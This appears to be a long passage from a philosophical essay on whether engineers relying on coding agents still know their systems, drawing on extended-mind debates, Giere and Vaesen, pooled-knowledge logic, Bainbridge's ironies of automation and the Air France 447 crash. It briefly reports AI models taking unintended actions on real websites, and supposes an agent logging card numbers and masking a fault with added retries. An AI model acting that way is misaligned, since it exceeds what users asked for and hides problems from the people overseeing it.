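Otto's notebook changes only when he writes in it, but a coding agent makes changes of its own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think this undermines one of the usual signs that a tool has become part of someone's thinking, which is that the user stops noticing it. The less a blind man notices his cane, the more directly it seems to respond to what he intends. They contrast the cane with a smart racket that anticipates a tennis player's strokes and alters them in ways she isn't fully aware of. She may feel completely absorbed in the game, but that no longer shows that the result is hers.

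An engineer who accepts one good suggestion after another may likewise feel that she is writing the program, even though the agent decided what to log. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo conclude that thinking with generative AI is closer to thinking with other people than to using a notebook, though not quite the same as either.

That doesn't rule out an extended mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs could be partly in another person, such as a secretary, an accountant or a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes, if there is enough trust, reliance and access. But storing a belief is different from making a decision. If the waiter remembers that you like the fish, perhaps he holds that belief for you. If he signs you up for a cooking course, you didn't decide to take one. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real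 websites during evaluations and internal use. It would be odd to call those actions the decisions of the people using Claude.

Smart and colleagues reverse the question and ask whether the database could be part of the *model's* extended mind, with Digital Andy in the role of Otto. They find two problems.

One is redundancy between the database and the model's training. When asked who Otto is, the model without the database gave an answer about the Germanic origins of the name. With the database, it identified the man with the notebook. But when Smart and colleagues told the model to impersonate Clark, it identified Otto without the database, so its training had evidently covered some of the same material. To see whether this matters, they imagine that Inga also keeps a notebook, although she could remember the address without it. They conclude that the notebook can still be part of her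 thinking when she uses it, as long as she doesn't look up the address and then ignore it.

The extended mind thesis doesn't require a person to forget what the outside resource contains. An engineer could have an agent as part of her mind and still understand the payment service herself. Even if minds do extend into agents, we would need a separate argument to show that she doesn't need that understanding.

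The other problem is agency. Otto decides when to open his notebook, but Digital Andy's model never decides to search the database. A separate app runs the search and gives the model the results. Since the process begins and ends with the app, one could just as well call the model part of the app's extended system. Mainly for this reason, the paper concludes that Digital Andy probably doesn't qualify, though according to a footnote, not all three authors agree on how much this matters. The paper adds that newer models, which decide when to search or use a tool, may avoid this problem.

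Coding agents are models of this newer kind, which complicates the engineer's position. Like the app, she starts the work with a request and ends it with her approval. In between, the agent decides which files to read, which commands to run and whether to ask her anything. It may then be more natural to see her as a resource for the agent than to see the agent as a resource for her.

### Parts that do different jobs

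Some later supporters of the extended mind would say that comparing an agent to a memory, point by point, is a mistake. *Hallucinating with AI* describes a "second wave" of theorists, including Richard Menary and John Sutton, who replaced parity with *complementarity*. On their view, an outside resource doesn't have to do what the brain does, and may be valuable because it does something different. For example, actors at the Globe Theatre in London used the stage, props and written plot diagrams to help them keep an enormous number of parts ready. A stage is nothing like a memory in the brain, but it helped the actors do something that would have been almost impossible with their own memory alone.

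Complementarity suits coding agents much better. An agent can search a million lines of code, which no person could do from memory, and the engineer can find out from a colleague what customers were promised. A complementarity theorist sees these differences as a reason to couple the two.

Proponents of complementarity also tend to hold that integration comes in degrees. Richard Heersmink, another philosopher in this tradition, lists several dimensions of integration, including how much information flows between person and resource, how accessible and durable the connection is, how far the person trusts the resource, how easily she can interpret what it provides, how far it has adapted to her and how much using it has changed her thinking. By these measures, Otto is closely integrated with his notebook, but a tourist who uses a metro map for three days is not closely integrated with the map.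 A coding agent would score high on access and information flow. It would score lower on durability if its provider keeps replacing the model, and its score on trust would depend on the engineer.

If the last dimension, changes in a person's own thinking, includes skills she has stopped practicing, then an engineer who can no longer trace a fault without the agent may count as more closely integrated with it for that reason. The theory can describe her condition accurately without implying that it is good, and a scale of integration doesn't identify a point at which forgetting becomes safe.

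Theorists also disagree about what integrates a technology into a cognitive system. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, some think it is the technology's causal role, while others think it is the way people physically manipulate it. Working out a sum on paper, for example, involves the hand and eye at every step. An agent that works alone for an hour looks like a poor candidate on the second view, though it might still qualify on the first.

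In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark still holds the general view. He says that recognizing how naturally people build tools into their thinking should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. That people have always thought with tools is a good reply to anyone who finds it unnatural to think with an agent, but it doesn't show whether a particular tool is a good one to think with.

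### Connected to the mind, or part of it?

Adams and Aizawa reject the whole approach. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that extended-mind theorists show that something is causally connected to a thinker, then wrongly conclude that it is part of the thinker's mind. They call this the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. Nerve cells, for example, make a muscle contract without being part of the muscle.

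In their view, a process is cognitive because of its own nature, and they propose two marks of cognition. The process has to involve content that, unlike the words in Otto's notebook, doesn't get its meaning from convention. It also has to work by the kinds of causal processes that psychologists find in brains, such as those behind the laws of memory.

Clark replies that the joke's reasoning would also rule out neurons as parts of a mind. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't see a spiral, but it is part of a system that does. The conditions about access and trust are meant to distinguish a resource that has become part of a cognitive system from one that the system merely uses, not to show that a notebook can think. Even if only certain kinds of things could be parts of a mind, some kind of coupling would still have to determine whose mind they were part of.

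This seems to answer the joke, though not the demand for an account of what makes a process cognitive. It also depends entirely on Clark's conditions, so it does little to support the case for an agent that fails several of them.

AI has also weakened an objection to the extended mind. Adams and Aizawa argued that brains process information differently from devices, citing as evidence that brains could handle language, recognize faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while personal computers, cell phones and DVD players could not. AI systems now do all three. They may still do them by different principles from the brain's, so the objection survives, but without one of its main pieces of evidence. If an agent's processing did turn out to be cognitive by its own nature, though, the agent would start to look like a second thinker working with the engineer, and the pair would again resemble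 Hutchins's teams.

The philosopher Robert Rupert defends a more cautious view, that cognition is *embedded* in its surroundings. People depend heavily on tools and arrange their thinking around them, but the thinking itself takes place in the person. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, the two views differ because extended-mind theorists hold that some of what we used to call the environment is literally part of the mind, and embedded theorists deny it. On Rupert's view, Otto knows where to find the information but doesn't know the information itself until he looks it up.

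Clark and Chalmers would say that this adds another pointless step. They may be right about Otto, who consults his notebook so regularly that mentioning it adds nothing to the explanation. But for the newcomer to the payment service, the step explains why card numbers reached the log: she didn't ask the agent what a payment request contains. If we say she believed all along that the request contained card numbers, we lose the most useful part of the explanation. The embedded view therefore seems the better description of coding agents as most engineers now use them, though an engineer with her own well-kept notes may be an exception.

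### The cost of trusting it like a memory

Clark's trust condition also creates a problem for anyone who uses the thesis to defend relying on agents. Clark and Chalmers describe Twin Otto, who mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. He believes the entry, so he walks to 51st Street. Nothing about how he uses the notebook would lead him to check the entry first, and if he did check every entry, the notebook would be much less like a memory.

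An engineer faces the same choice with an agent that makes mistakes. If she trusts it as Otto trusts his notebook, it comes closer to being part of her mind, and its errors become her beliefs. If she reads each change skeptically, she can catch more errors, but she is then treating the agent like a colleague, and it is harder to say that she knows the information it holds.

The same problem affects attempts to measure coupling. In *Position: AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) suggest that how closely a person and an AI system are coupled could be measured by how far the person's conclusions differ from the system's suggestions. An engineer who accepted every suggestion, right or wrong, would then presumably count as very closely coupled. Gutoreva and colleagues do warn against *cognitive surrender*, in which people hand over their judgment without reflection.

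Even Inga doesn't trust her memory blindly. If she arrives at 53rd Street and finds a parking garage, she will wonder whether she remembered the address correctly. Clark's condition is only that information should not *usually* face scrutiny, so an engineer may still meet it if she accepts routine changes without review but checks those that touch card numbers. But she has to recognize those changes, and in the payment case the dangerous one looked like an ordinary log line.

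Research on automation bias bears on whether people can stay selectively suspicious of a tool that is nearly always right. The extended mind supports the reliance claim only if engineers who trust their agents as they trust their own memory keep catching the serious errors, even after their own knowledge of the system has faded.

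## The reply that only persons know

An agent may not be part of the engineer's mind, but her lost knowledge might matter less if the pair itself knew things. Ronald Giere, who applied Hutchins's account of ships to science, thought that people and machines can together produce results that none of them could produce alone, but that only the people know anything. In 2007 he described this position as distributed cognition without distributed knowing. Brown's *Science as socially distributed cognition* describes it as the more cautious of two ways to understand distributed cognition.

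### The telescope and the desktop computer

Giere's main example is the Hubble Space Telescope. Its images of distant galaxies depend on detectors, computers in orbit and on the ground, relay satellites and a large staff. Giere (2003), in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, argues that the cognition is spread over this whole system, but that cognitive science needs no notion of distributed knowledge "beyond simple collective knowledge". He thinks it has even less need for distributed minds or consciousness.

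Vaesen, in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, reports a smaller example that Giere used to defend this view. A person can multiply 10-digit numbers much faster with a desktop computer than alone, so the person and computer together do something cognitive. But it would be odd to say that the person-plus-computer has forgotten the answer, or regrets forgetting it. We would say that only of the person. Giere likewise holds that, in the navigation team, only the navigator, and perhaps his assistant, knows the ship's position until the navigator announces it.

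Hutchins rejects this restriction, saying in a passage Vaesen quotes that applying the language of minds to a ship's crew is "not a metaphorical extension at all". He argues that engineers modeled the computer on organized groups of people and psychologists then modeled the mind on the computer, so the vocabulary belonged to such groups first. That may be true of words like "storage" and "processing", but people were saying "know" and "forget" long before there were computers.

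For a scientist to know a result, Giere requires only that she know the process behind it is reliable, or know what the whole system can do. An astronomer doesn't have to understand every circuit in the telescope. By the same standard, an engineer could know that a change works without reading every line, provided she knows how reliable the agent and the tests are for that kind of change. The engineer who approved the log line didn't meet even this standard, because no test checked what the log contained.

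### Where data becomes knowledge

Vaesen argues that Giere can't keep distributed cognition and also restrict knowledge to people. To explain how a system does its job, we normally divide the job into smaller and different ones. No single part of a watch keeps time, for example. Vaesen divides the telescope's job, producing knowledge about the universe, into four steps:

1. capture the data
2. send it to Earth
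3. put it into a form that people can read
4. turn it into knowledge.

If only people can know things, the fourth step happens in an astronomer's head. One part then does the job meant for the whole system, and the other three only supply it with data. That leaves two systems, an instrument that delivers evidence and a scientist who thinks about it, which is the traditional picture Giere wanted to replace. Vaesen says that even if the machinery produced a brilliant report on the age of the universe, Giere would have to hold that there was no knowledge until a scientist endorsed it.

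One could object that producing knowledge differs from having it, so instruments might help produce knowledge that only people can have. Vaesen replies that correct data becomes knowledge when somebody justifies and endorses it, which, on Giere's view, only a person can do.

This seems too quick. A bakery turns flour into bread. The bread first exists in the oven, but the oven only turns dough into bread, so it doesn't do the whole bakery's job. Similarly, the astronomer turns images into knowledge, while the whole system turns faint light into knowledge. Vaesen's weaker argument is that the two-system description explains just as much with fewer new ideas. That description fits fairly well when an agent works alone for an hour and then hands over a finished change. It is less convincing when an engineer and an agent exchange questions every minute, since it is hard to say where one contribution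 ends and the other begins.

In *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, Giere replies that Vaesen misinterprets the parity principle, which Giere rejects anyway, and that scientific cognition can center on humans without being confined to them. Rhee (2017), in *Can Scientific Cognition Be Distributed?*, finds this defense inadequate. Magnus and McClamrock (2014), in *Friends with benefits!*, sympathize with Vaesen but note that their own definition of distributed cognition, the two-part test from Magnus's earlier work, is compatible with either view.

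Vaesen sees three options. We can accept that machines may produce knowledge with no human involved, redefine knowledge so that correct data is enough, or keep the traditional picture until someone shows that the distributed one explains more. He prefers the last. Redefining knowledge would make the location claim easy to defend but nearly worthless. If having correct information is enough for knowing, then a file that lists the contents of a payment request knows that the request contains card numbers, just as the pair does.

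### Can a group know what no member knows?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about groups of people. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have run the whole experiment or checked every colleague's part. Hardwig thought that either a person can know such a result by having good reason to think that others have the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no individual does.

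On the first option, only persons know things. This resembles what Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, calls socially facilitated knowledge, where other people help explain someone's success without becoming part of her thinking. Most of what engineers know about the libraries and operating systems their programs depend on seems to be knowledge of this kind.

But each part of the physics experiment had somebody who could vouch for it. If an agent writes a change and the engineer approves it without understanding it, there may be nobody who can vouch for the change. Giere would say that nobody knows whether it is safe, unless the engineer has other evidence that the process is reliable. Someone who thinks agents can know things might say that the agent knows.

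Alexander Bird defends the second option in *Social Knowing* (2010). He imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery in a journal. Years later, the scientist has died, and everyone who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Then a researcher in another field searches the indexes, finds the paper and uses it. Bird argues that the discovery was part of scientific knowledge the whole time, even when no individual knew it, because it was available to anyone who needed it.

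Jennifer Lackey objects, in *Socially Extended Knowledge* (2014), that this separates knowledge from action and assertion. If you know something, you can normally act on it and tell others, but nobody can do either while everyone has forgotten the paper. Suppose the paper shows that a common drug is dangerous. On Bird's view, the medical community knows this even while doctors go on prescribing the drug and tell anyone who asks that it's safe.

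The log line fits Lackey's objection well. If the pair knew that the line would put card numbers in the log, it approved the line despite knowing this. Bird's supporters could reply that individuals also fail to act on what they know, and that searching an index does for a community what a reminder does for a person. That's a fair comparison, but someone still has to make the search, and engineers and agents may work for years without either one bringing up information that was available to them.

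*Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* sides with the group, using Charles Babbage's discussion of the division of mental labor to argue that philosophers pay too little attention to how thinking is spread over many people. Babbage's best-known example, published in 1832, was a French project to calculate enormous mathematical tables. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple sums, and 60 to 80 others did the sums. Babbage reported that nine out of ten of this last group could only add and subtract, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more mathematics.

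Here people performed better with less knowledge, but they worked under mathematicians who knew what the numbers were for. An engineer who no longer understands the code is like a mathematician who approves the tables but can only add and subtract.

Adams, a critic of the extended mind, still thinks that people who form an intention together may also have joint knowledge, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Extended Epistemology*. Two engineers who plan a release together might qualify. An engineer and an AI agent would qualify only if agents can share intentions, which is at least as controversial as whether they can know things.

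### Adding up the pair's information

Logicians can define what a group would know if its members shared everything, without first deciding whether groups really know things. They call this distributed knowledge, though *pooled knowledge* is harder to confuse with distributed cognition. *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (Crescenzi, 2026) gives the example of one person who knows only *p* and another who knows only that *p* implies *q*. The two have pooled knowledge of *q*.

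The usual definition of pooled knowledge starts from a list of *states*, the different ways things might be. A member of the group knows *p* if *p* is true in every state that this member can't rule out. The group has pooled knowledge of *p* if *p* is true in every state that no member can rule out. In symbols, let P₁ and P₂ be the sets of states that the first and second members of a pair can't rule out. The pair has pooled knowledge of *p* when *p* is true everywhere in P₁ ∩ P₂, the states in both sets.

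The payment case needs only four states. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent has no information about the shop's rule and the engineer doesn't know what the new line writes to the log.

| State | Rule forbids card numbers in logs | New line logs card numbers | Line breaks the rule | Engineer can rule it out | Agent can rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the real one) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
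| 2 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The engineer can rule out every state except 1 and 2. The line is harmless in state 2, so she doesn't know that it breaks the rule. The agent can rule out every state except 1 and 3, and since the line is harmless in state 3, the agent doesn't know either. Combining their information leaves only state 1 ({1, 2} ∩ {1, 3} = {1}), where the line breaks the rule. The pair therefore has pooled knowledge of the violation when she approves the line.

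Crescenzi quotes a standard description of pooled knowledge as what a "wise man" would know if he knew everything that each member knows. In the payment team, neither the engineer nor the agent knows both the rule and what the line records. The engineer could have asked what the line records, or she could have told the agent the rule. Until one of them knows both, their pooled knowledge of the violation can't lead either of them to remove the line.

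One message is enough here because the remaining inference is easy. The standard definition of pooled knowledge assumes that everyone draws every conclusion that follows from their information. Crescenzi studies what happens when people don't, using an example we can picture with an alarm. Bob has an alarm that always sounds when a payment fails. When it sounds, he knows that a payment has failed, but when it's silent, he doesn't realize that no payment has failed. Carol has no alarm but reasons perfectly. By the standard definition, the two have no pooled knowledge that all is well when the alarm is silent. But if Bob tells Carol everything he knows, she can work it out because he doesn't mention a failed payment, and then tell him.

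Crescenzi shows that in some groups, no single member can make all the inferences that the others make. Two members then have to share what they know, think about it, and share their conclusions in a second round. An engineer and an agent may well be such a group, and a single question and answer might not be enough for them to reach everything they could infer together. Carol's reasoning also depends on knowing how Bob's alarm works. Likewise, an engineer can treat an agent's silence about card numbers as good news only if she knows that the agent would have mentioned them.

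The assumption of perfect reasoning also hides part of what went wrong with the log line. In the original story, the agent probably had both facts, so by the standard definition it knew about the violation on its own, but it still wrote the line. Better communication might have prevented the mistake, but the agent might also have avoided it by connecting the two facts without a prompt.

### Knowing enough to ask

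*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) applies the same kind of logic to people who supervise machines. In one example, a driver has just passed a 25 mph speed-limit sign while her speedometer reads 40. She can conclude that she may get a ticket, but only because she already knows what happens to people who speed. Moses and Shamo call this background knowledge her mental model and count it separately from what the instruments display.

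They require that an operator can always tell when a system's current behavior is bad, but not that she knows everything it might do, which would be impossible for any system of realistic size. The payment engineer doesn't meet this requirement, even though she knows the rule and has the log line on her screen. She has to see that it matters whether a payment request includes card numbers before she can ask whether it does. If she had forgotten the rule, she would have had even less reason to ask.

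She could instead ask a general question, such as whether the change breaks any rules, or tell the agent to raise any concerns before she approves its work. She then needs to know less, because the agent has to make the connection. But the agent may list a dozen concerns, most of them trivial, and she has to recognize that the one about card numbers is serious. That still takes some knowledge, though much less than thinking of the concern herself.

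None of this shows that the agent knows anything in Giere's sense. In Moses and Shamo's framework, an agent can be a person, a processor or a physical object, and what it knows depends only on the information available to it. They put quotation marks around "knowledge" when they apply it to nonhuman agents. Giere could accept the whole table of states and still say that only the engineer knows anything. The location claim is true in this sense, but it is also true of an engineer and a shelf of manuals she has never opened.

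### Sabinus and his slaves

Some philosophers, including John Greco, think that a person knows something only if she deserves credit for being right about it. Greco writes that "when we say that someone knows something, we credit them for getting it right". Vaesen (2010), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, explains the idea with a bad archer whose arrow hits a boar because the wind blows it back on course, not because of the archer's skill. Similarly, someone who mistakes a dog for a sheep may believe that there is a sheep in the field and be right only by luck, because a real one is standing behind a rock, so she doesn't know that a sheep is there.

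Suppose an engineer approves a safe change but would have approved an unsafe version just as readily. Her belief that the change is safe is then true because of the agent's work, not her judgment. In a similar example from Lackey, a man called Morris arrives in Chicago and asks the first adult he meets how to find the Sears Tower. Lackey thinks Morris comes to know where it is, although the credit belongs to the stranger. Wayne Riggs, who defends the credit theory, doubts that Morris knows, since he simply accepted what a random stranger said.

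Most engineers are better placed than Morris. An engineer who has seen an agent make a hundred similar changes correctly deserves some credit for knowing when to trust it. But she deserves that credit only for the kinds of change she has seen, and only if she would have noticed the failures.

In a letter translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Buying Erudition* (2023), Seneca describes an extreme case of relying on other people's learning. Calvisius Sabinus was a rich Roman with such a poor memory that he forgot the names of Odysseus and Achilles. He wanted to seem educated, so he paid 100,000 sesterces each for slaves who had memorized the poets, one for Homer, one for Hesiod and one for each of the nine lyric poets. At dinner they sat at his feet and supplied him with verses, but he often forgot the words halfway through a line. Sabinus believed that he knew whatever anyone in his household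 knew.

A guest called Satellius told Sabinus that he could have bought a whole library instead. Satellius then urged Sabinus, who was sickly and thin, to take up wrestling. When Sabinus protested that he was barely alive, Satellius pointed out how many strong slaves he had. The joke works because nobody would say Sabinus had become strong, however many matches his slaves won.

In *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, Wheeler argues that Sabinus was nearly right, because a person deserves credit for what a resource contributes if they own it in the right sense. For Wheeler, they own it in that sense when it works as an integrated part of their own thinking. Sabinus's mistake was to think that buying people was enough. Credit therefore depends on the same questions of trust and integration that decide whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. A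 company that pays for an agent, or an engineer with an account, owns the agent only in the sense that Sabinus owned his slaves.

But integration doesn't obviously settle the question either. Imagine a slave had whispered the right verses to Sabinus so quickly and reliably, for so many years, that Sabinus came to depend on the whispers as we depend on memory. Most people would probably still say that the slave knew Homer, not Sabinus. The case is less clear with an AI agent, because there may be nobody else to credit with the knowledge.

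Without some such condition, people would know absurd amounts. *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge* (2014) argues that if the mind extends to online resources, anyone who relies on a phone has millions of beliefs about things like the birth dates of Moroccan politicians. It also argues that the conditions philosophers have proposed to prevent this don't work.

Credit theories aren't always limited to individuals. *Evaluating distributed cognition* (2014) adapts one to information processing spread over a large social network. Palermos combines a closely related theory with extended and distributed cognition in *Active Externalism, Virtue Reliabilism and Scientific Knowledge*. If being right can be due to a team's ability, it seems natural to say that the team knows. So anyone who believes that only persons know still has to show that only persons can earn credit.

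### The baggage inspector

Vaesen rejects the strong form of the credit theory because of a case about airport security. Inspectors who watch X-ray images of harmless luggage lose concentration, and within half an hour their performance drops by almost 50%. To keep inspectors alert, newer scanners sometimes add a false image of a weapon or bomb to the picture. An inspector who clicks on it sees a message that it was a test. Vaesen imagines an inspector called Sissi, who spots a real bomb on a new scanner and would have missed it on the old one.

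Vaesen thinks that Sissi clearly knows about the bomb. But her abilities are the same as before, so she is right mainly because of the scanner, or the supervisor who helped to design it. She has knowledge without deserving most of the credit. A defender of the theory could say that she deserves some of the credit, and that some is enough for knowledge. Vaesen replies that lucky guesses would then count as knowledge again, because the person who mistakes a dog for a sheep also contributes something by using her eyes.

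Wheeler answers that the example is unusual because it depends on Sissi's abilities staying exactly the same while the machine makes the difference between success and failure. People who use a phone to look something up normally choose a source, read it and judge it, so they earn credit in the ordinary way. Wheeler adds, and Vaesen accepts, that if the scanner were part of Sissi's thinking, her extended abilities would explain her success and she would deserve the credit.

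For engineering, the example seems more useful as a design than as a refutation. Travelers are safer because of the new scanner, and it doesn't matter to them who deserves the credit. This counts against the view that a system can be trustworthy only if the person in it gets the credit. But the scanner works by keeping Sissi looking for weapons. She still has to know what a bomb looks like on the screen, and the false images make her use that knowledge more often. An agent that takes over the engineer's work and leaves her to approve the results may lead her to use her knowledge less often.

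### Must someone understand it?

The knowledge discussed so far has mostly been knowledge of facts, which two parties can easily divide and recombine. Understanding is harder to divide. Someone who understands the payment service can say what would happen if two steps were swapped, or why a check that looks unnecessary has to stay. Many philosophers describe understanding as *grasping* how things depend on one another, which seems to require a single mind.

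Wheeler discusses Kenneth Aizawa's example of the problem. Otis, a chemistry student, misses all his classes, copies facts from his textbook onto cards, smuggles them into the exam and gets an A. When his tutor objects, Otis argues that the cards are part of his extended mind, so he knew the material. Aizawa sides with the tutor, because Otis didn't use the abilities the exam was meant to test. Wheeler thinks Otis might win an appeal if he had used the cards long enough for them to become a normal part of his thinking.

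But Wheeler also assumes that answering the questions correctly takes some understanding, and he allows that this understanding may come mainly from Otis's brain. The best version of Otis's defense therefore assumes that he understands some chemistry. If he could only find and copy out the card that matched each question, a question that none of the cards covered would reveal his lack of understanding.

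The philosopher Adam Toon argues in *Where Is the Understanding?* that understanding is often spread across brain, body and world. This is plausible for someone who can explain a planet's orbit only with a pencil and a diagram. She draws, checks the drawing and corrects it, and we wouldn't normally deny that she understands orbits just because she can't do this with her eyes closed. An engineer who follows a payment through a diagram that the agent drew for her could be in the same position. But in both cases a person is working out how the parts fit together, which the engineer isn't doing if she only passes a colleague's question to the agent and sends back the answer.

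It's harder to say whether the pair could understand something that neither member does. Suppose a colleague asks what would happen if the log line came two steps later. The engineer knows what the rule forbids, and the agent can trace where the service replaces each card number with a harmless code. After a short exchange, they answer correctly that the line would be safe. If they can answer most such questions, a philosopher who treats understanding as an ability could say that the pair understands the service. A philosopher who thinks understanding requires someone to grasp how the service works would say that the engineer came to understand it during the exchange, if she followed the explanation. Before then, on this view, there was only information from which someone could have worked it out. Naur's view of programs is closer to this second position.

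The two descriptions predict the same answers to the colleague's questions, but they differ more in what they predict when nobody asks anything. Toon (2014), in *Friends at last?*, raises a related problem for distributed cognition. According to Magnus and McClamrock, he argues that Hutchins's analysis can explain why the plotter draws a particular line, but not why the crew carries out the whole procedure. They reply that we can explain the procedure by looking at a larger system, in which the crew finds the ship's position in order to steer and the ship sails because the navy needs it to.

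On the ship, though, the plotter knows that the goal is to stay off the rocks and can act on this when a reading looks strange. The payment engineer asked for failures that were easier to diagnose and said nothing about who reads the logs. If an engineer had read the change with a clear understanding of why the service replaces card numbers, she would have had a reason to stop at the line without being asked about it. An agent might do the same if it had been given that reason or had worked it out from the code.

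## The safety case: knowledge as a reserve for failures

The safety case does not require settling the dispute over who knows what. Someone responsible for a payment service mainly wants to know what happens when part of the system fails, and whether the remaining people and tools can cope. On this view, an engineer's understanding is a reserve. It may contribute nothing for months, and its value depends on what she can still do with it when the agent is unavailable or wrong.

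Surgeons have begun to discuss the same kind of reserve. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) call it AI independence, the ability to practice safely when AI is unavailable or wrong, and consider it more important than skill in using AI. An engineer whose agent is unavailable knows that she has to do the work herself, but if the agent is wrong, she has to notice that first.

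### What automation leaves to people

The best-known argument for keeping such a reserve comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mostly about industrial plants where computers had taken over the controls from human operators.

She argued that designers may automate because they consider operators unreliable, yet they leave those operators every task they can't work out how to automate. The operators have to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails. A *takeover* is the moment when a person must do what the automation was doing.

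Taking over manual control requires more skill than ordinary operation. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. And because he takes over only when something is probably already wrong, he can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

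Knowledge of the plant has the same problem. Operators who meet an unfamiliar fault have to invent a response, which requires understanding how the plant works. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge also thought that people develop this kind of knowledge only by applying it and seeing what happens, so lectures can't replace practice. Automation takes away most of that practice, but operators still have to handle the unfamiliar faults, for which they need it most.

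The damage may take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that such systems are "riding on their skills", which later operators won't have. A company could introduce agents, watch its senior engineers catch nearly every mistake for five years, and still learn little about how their successors will do. Vaishya and Vaish see a similar difference between experienced surgeons, who can test an AI recommendation against years of cases, and trainees, who may have nothing to test it against.

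Even a well-practiced expert needs to know what the system is doing right now. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. An engineer called at 3 a.m. is in a similar position if the agent has changed the service forty times since she last read the code.

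Watching for faults isn't easy either. Bainbridge cites studies in which even motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happened on it. Plants need alarms for this reason, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic system may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A coding agent might do this by adding another retry each time payments fail, keeping the service running while the underlying problem gets worse.

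Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

Unlike the automation in those plants, a coding agent can work on a fault that nobody foresaw and explain the code to the person who has to repair it. Software teams also often have hours to think, and Bainbridge wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, ufried still finds most of Bainbridge's observations relevant to office work that AI agents do while a person monitors them. The problems she described seem most worrying where an engineer has to act within minutes or notice a fault that sets off no alarm.

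### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders, which search teams recovered from the Atlantic 23 months after the crash.

At 2:10:05 UTC the captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer matched, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode that lacks the usual protection against stalling.

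At first, the pilots needed only small corrections to keep the wings level, because the plane was holding its altitude almost by itself. But the copilot flying the plane also pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed. In less than a minute, it was outside the conditions in which it could keep flying. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. Nobody in the cockpit identified the stall. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

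The BEA estimates that the original fault affected each of the three speed displays for little more than a minute at most. It describes the fault as a "simple" loss of airspeed information that the crew probably never understood.

The copilots had received no in-flight training at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practiced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, with a warning they knew was coming. Air France's manual devoted 38 pages to the physics of high-altitude flight, and aspiring airline pilots are supposed to study the subject. The BEA took the climb as a sign that the pilots hadn't absorbed it, as Bainbridge would have expected of knowledge that people learn in a classroom and never use.

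The BEA also criticized the assumptions behind the safety system. The system relied on pilots to remember how to recognize an approaching stall, which they may encounter only a few times in a career. It also relied on them to control the plane and diagnose the fault before choosing the right procedure. Once the pilots lost control of the flight path, they could no longer work out what was wrong, so the written procedure did not help them.

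Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, cite the crash as a case of skill degradation. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because the BEA passage they quote is about training the pilots never received, and the pilots may not have had the skill to lose. Automation still helps explain the gap, since pilots hardly ever fly by hand at cruising altitude and so get little practice there.

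The cockpit's design also made the problem much harder. The cockpit displayed no message that the computers had rejected the speed readings. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back, and it may have encouraged the copilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so lowering the nose, the correct response, could set it off again. A pilot who understood high-altitude flight better would have had a better chance, but we can't tell from one accident how much better.

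In earlier incidents, other crews had lost their speed readings and repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, but their planes hadn't strayed far from their flight paths. Air France, Airbus and the authorities therefore wrongly considered the risk under control. A software company could make the same mistake if it looks only at how its incidents ended and not at whether the engineers understood them.

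In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the AF447 crash, holding them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). The court said they should have dealt sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training (Airways, *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*). Airbus (2026) announced a further appeal and pointed out that the judgment contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions. If the ruling stands, it places responsibility for the missing reserve of knowledge on the organizations that were supposed to provide it, not on the people who lacked it.

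### Hand-flying and thinking in the simulator

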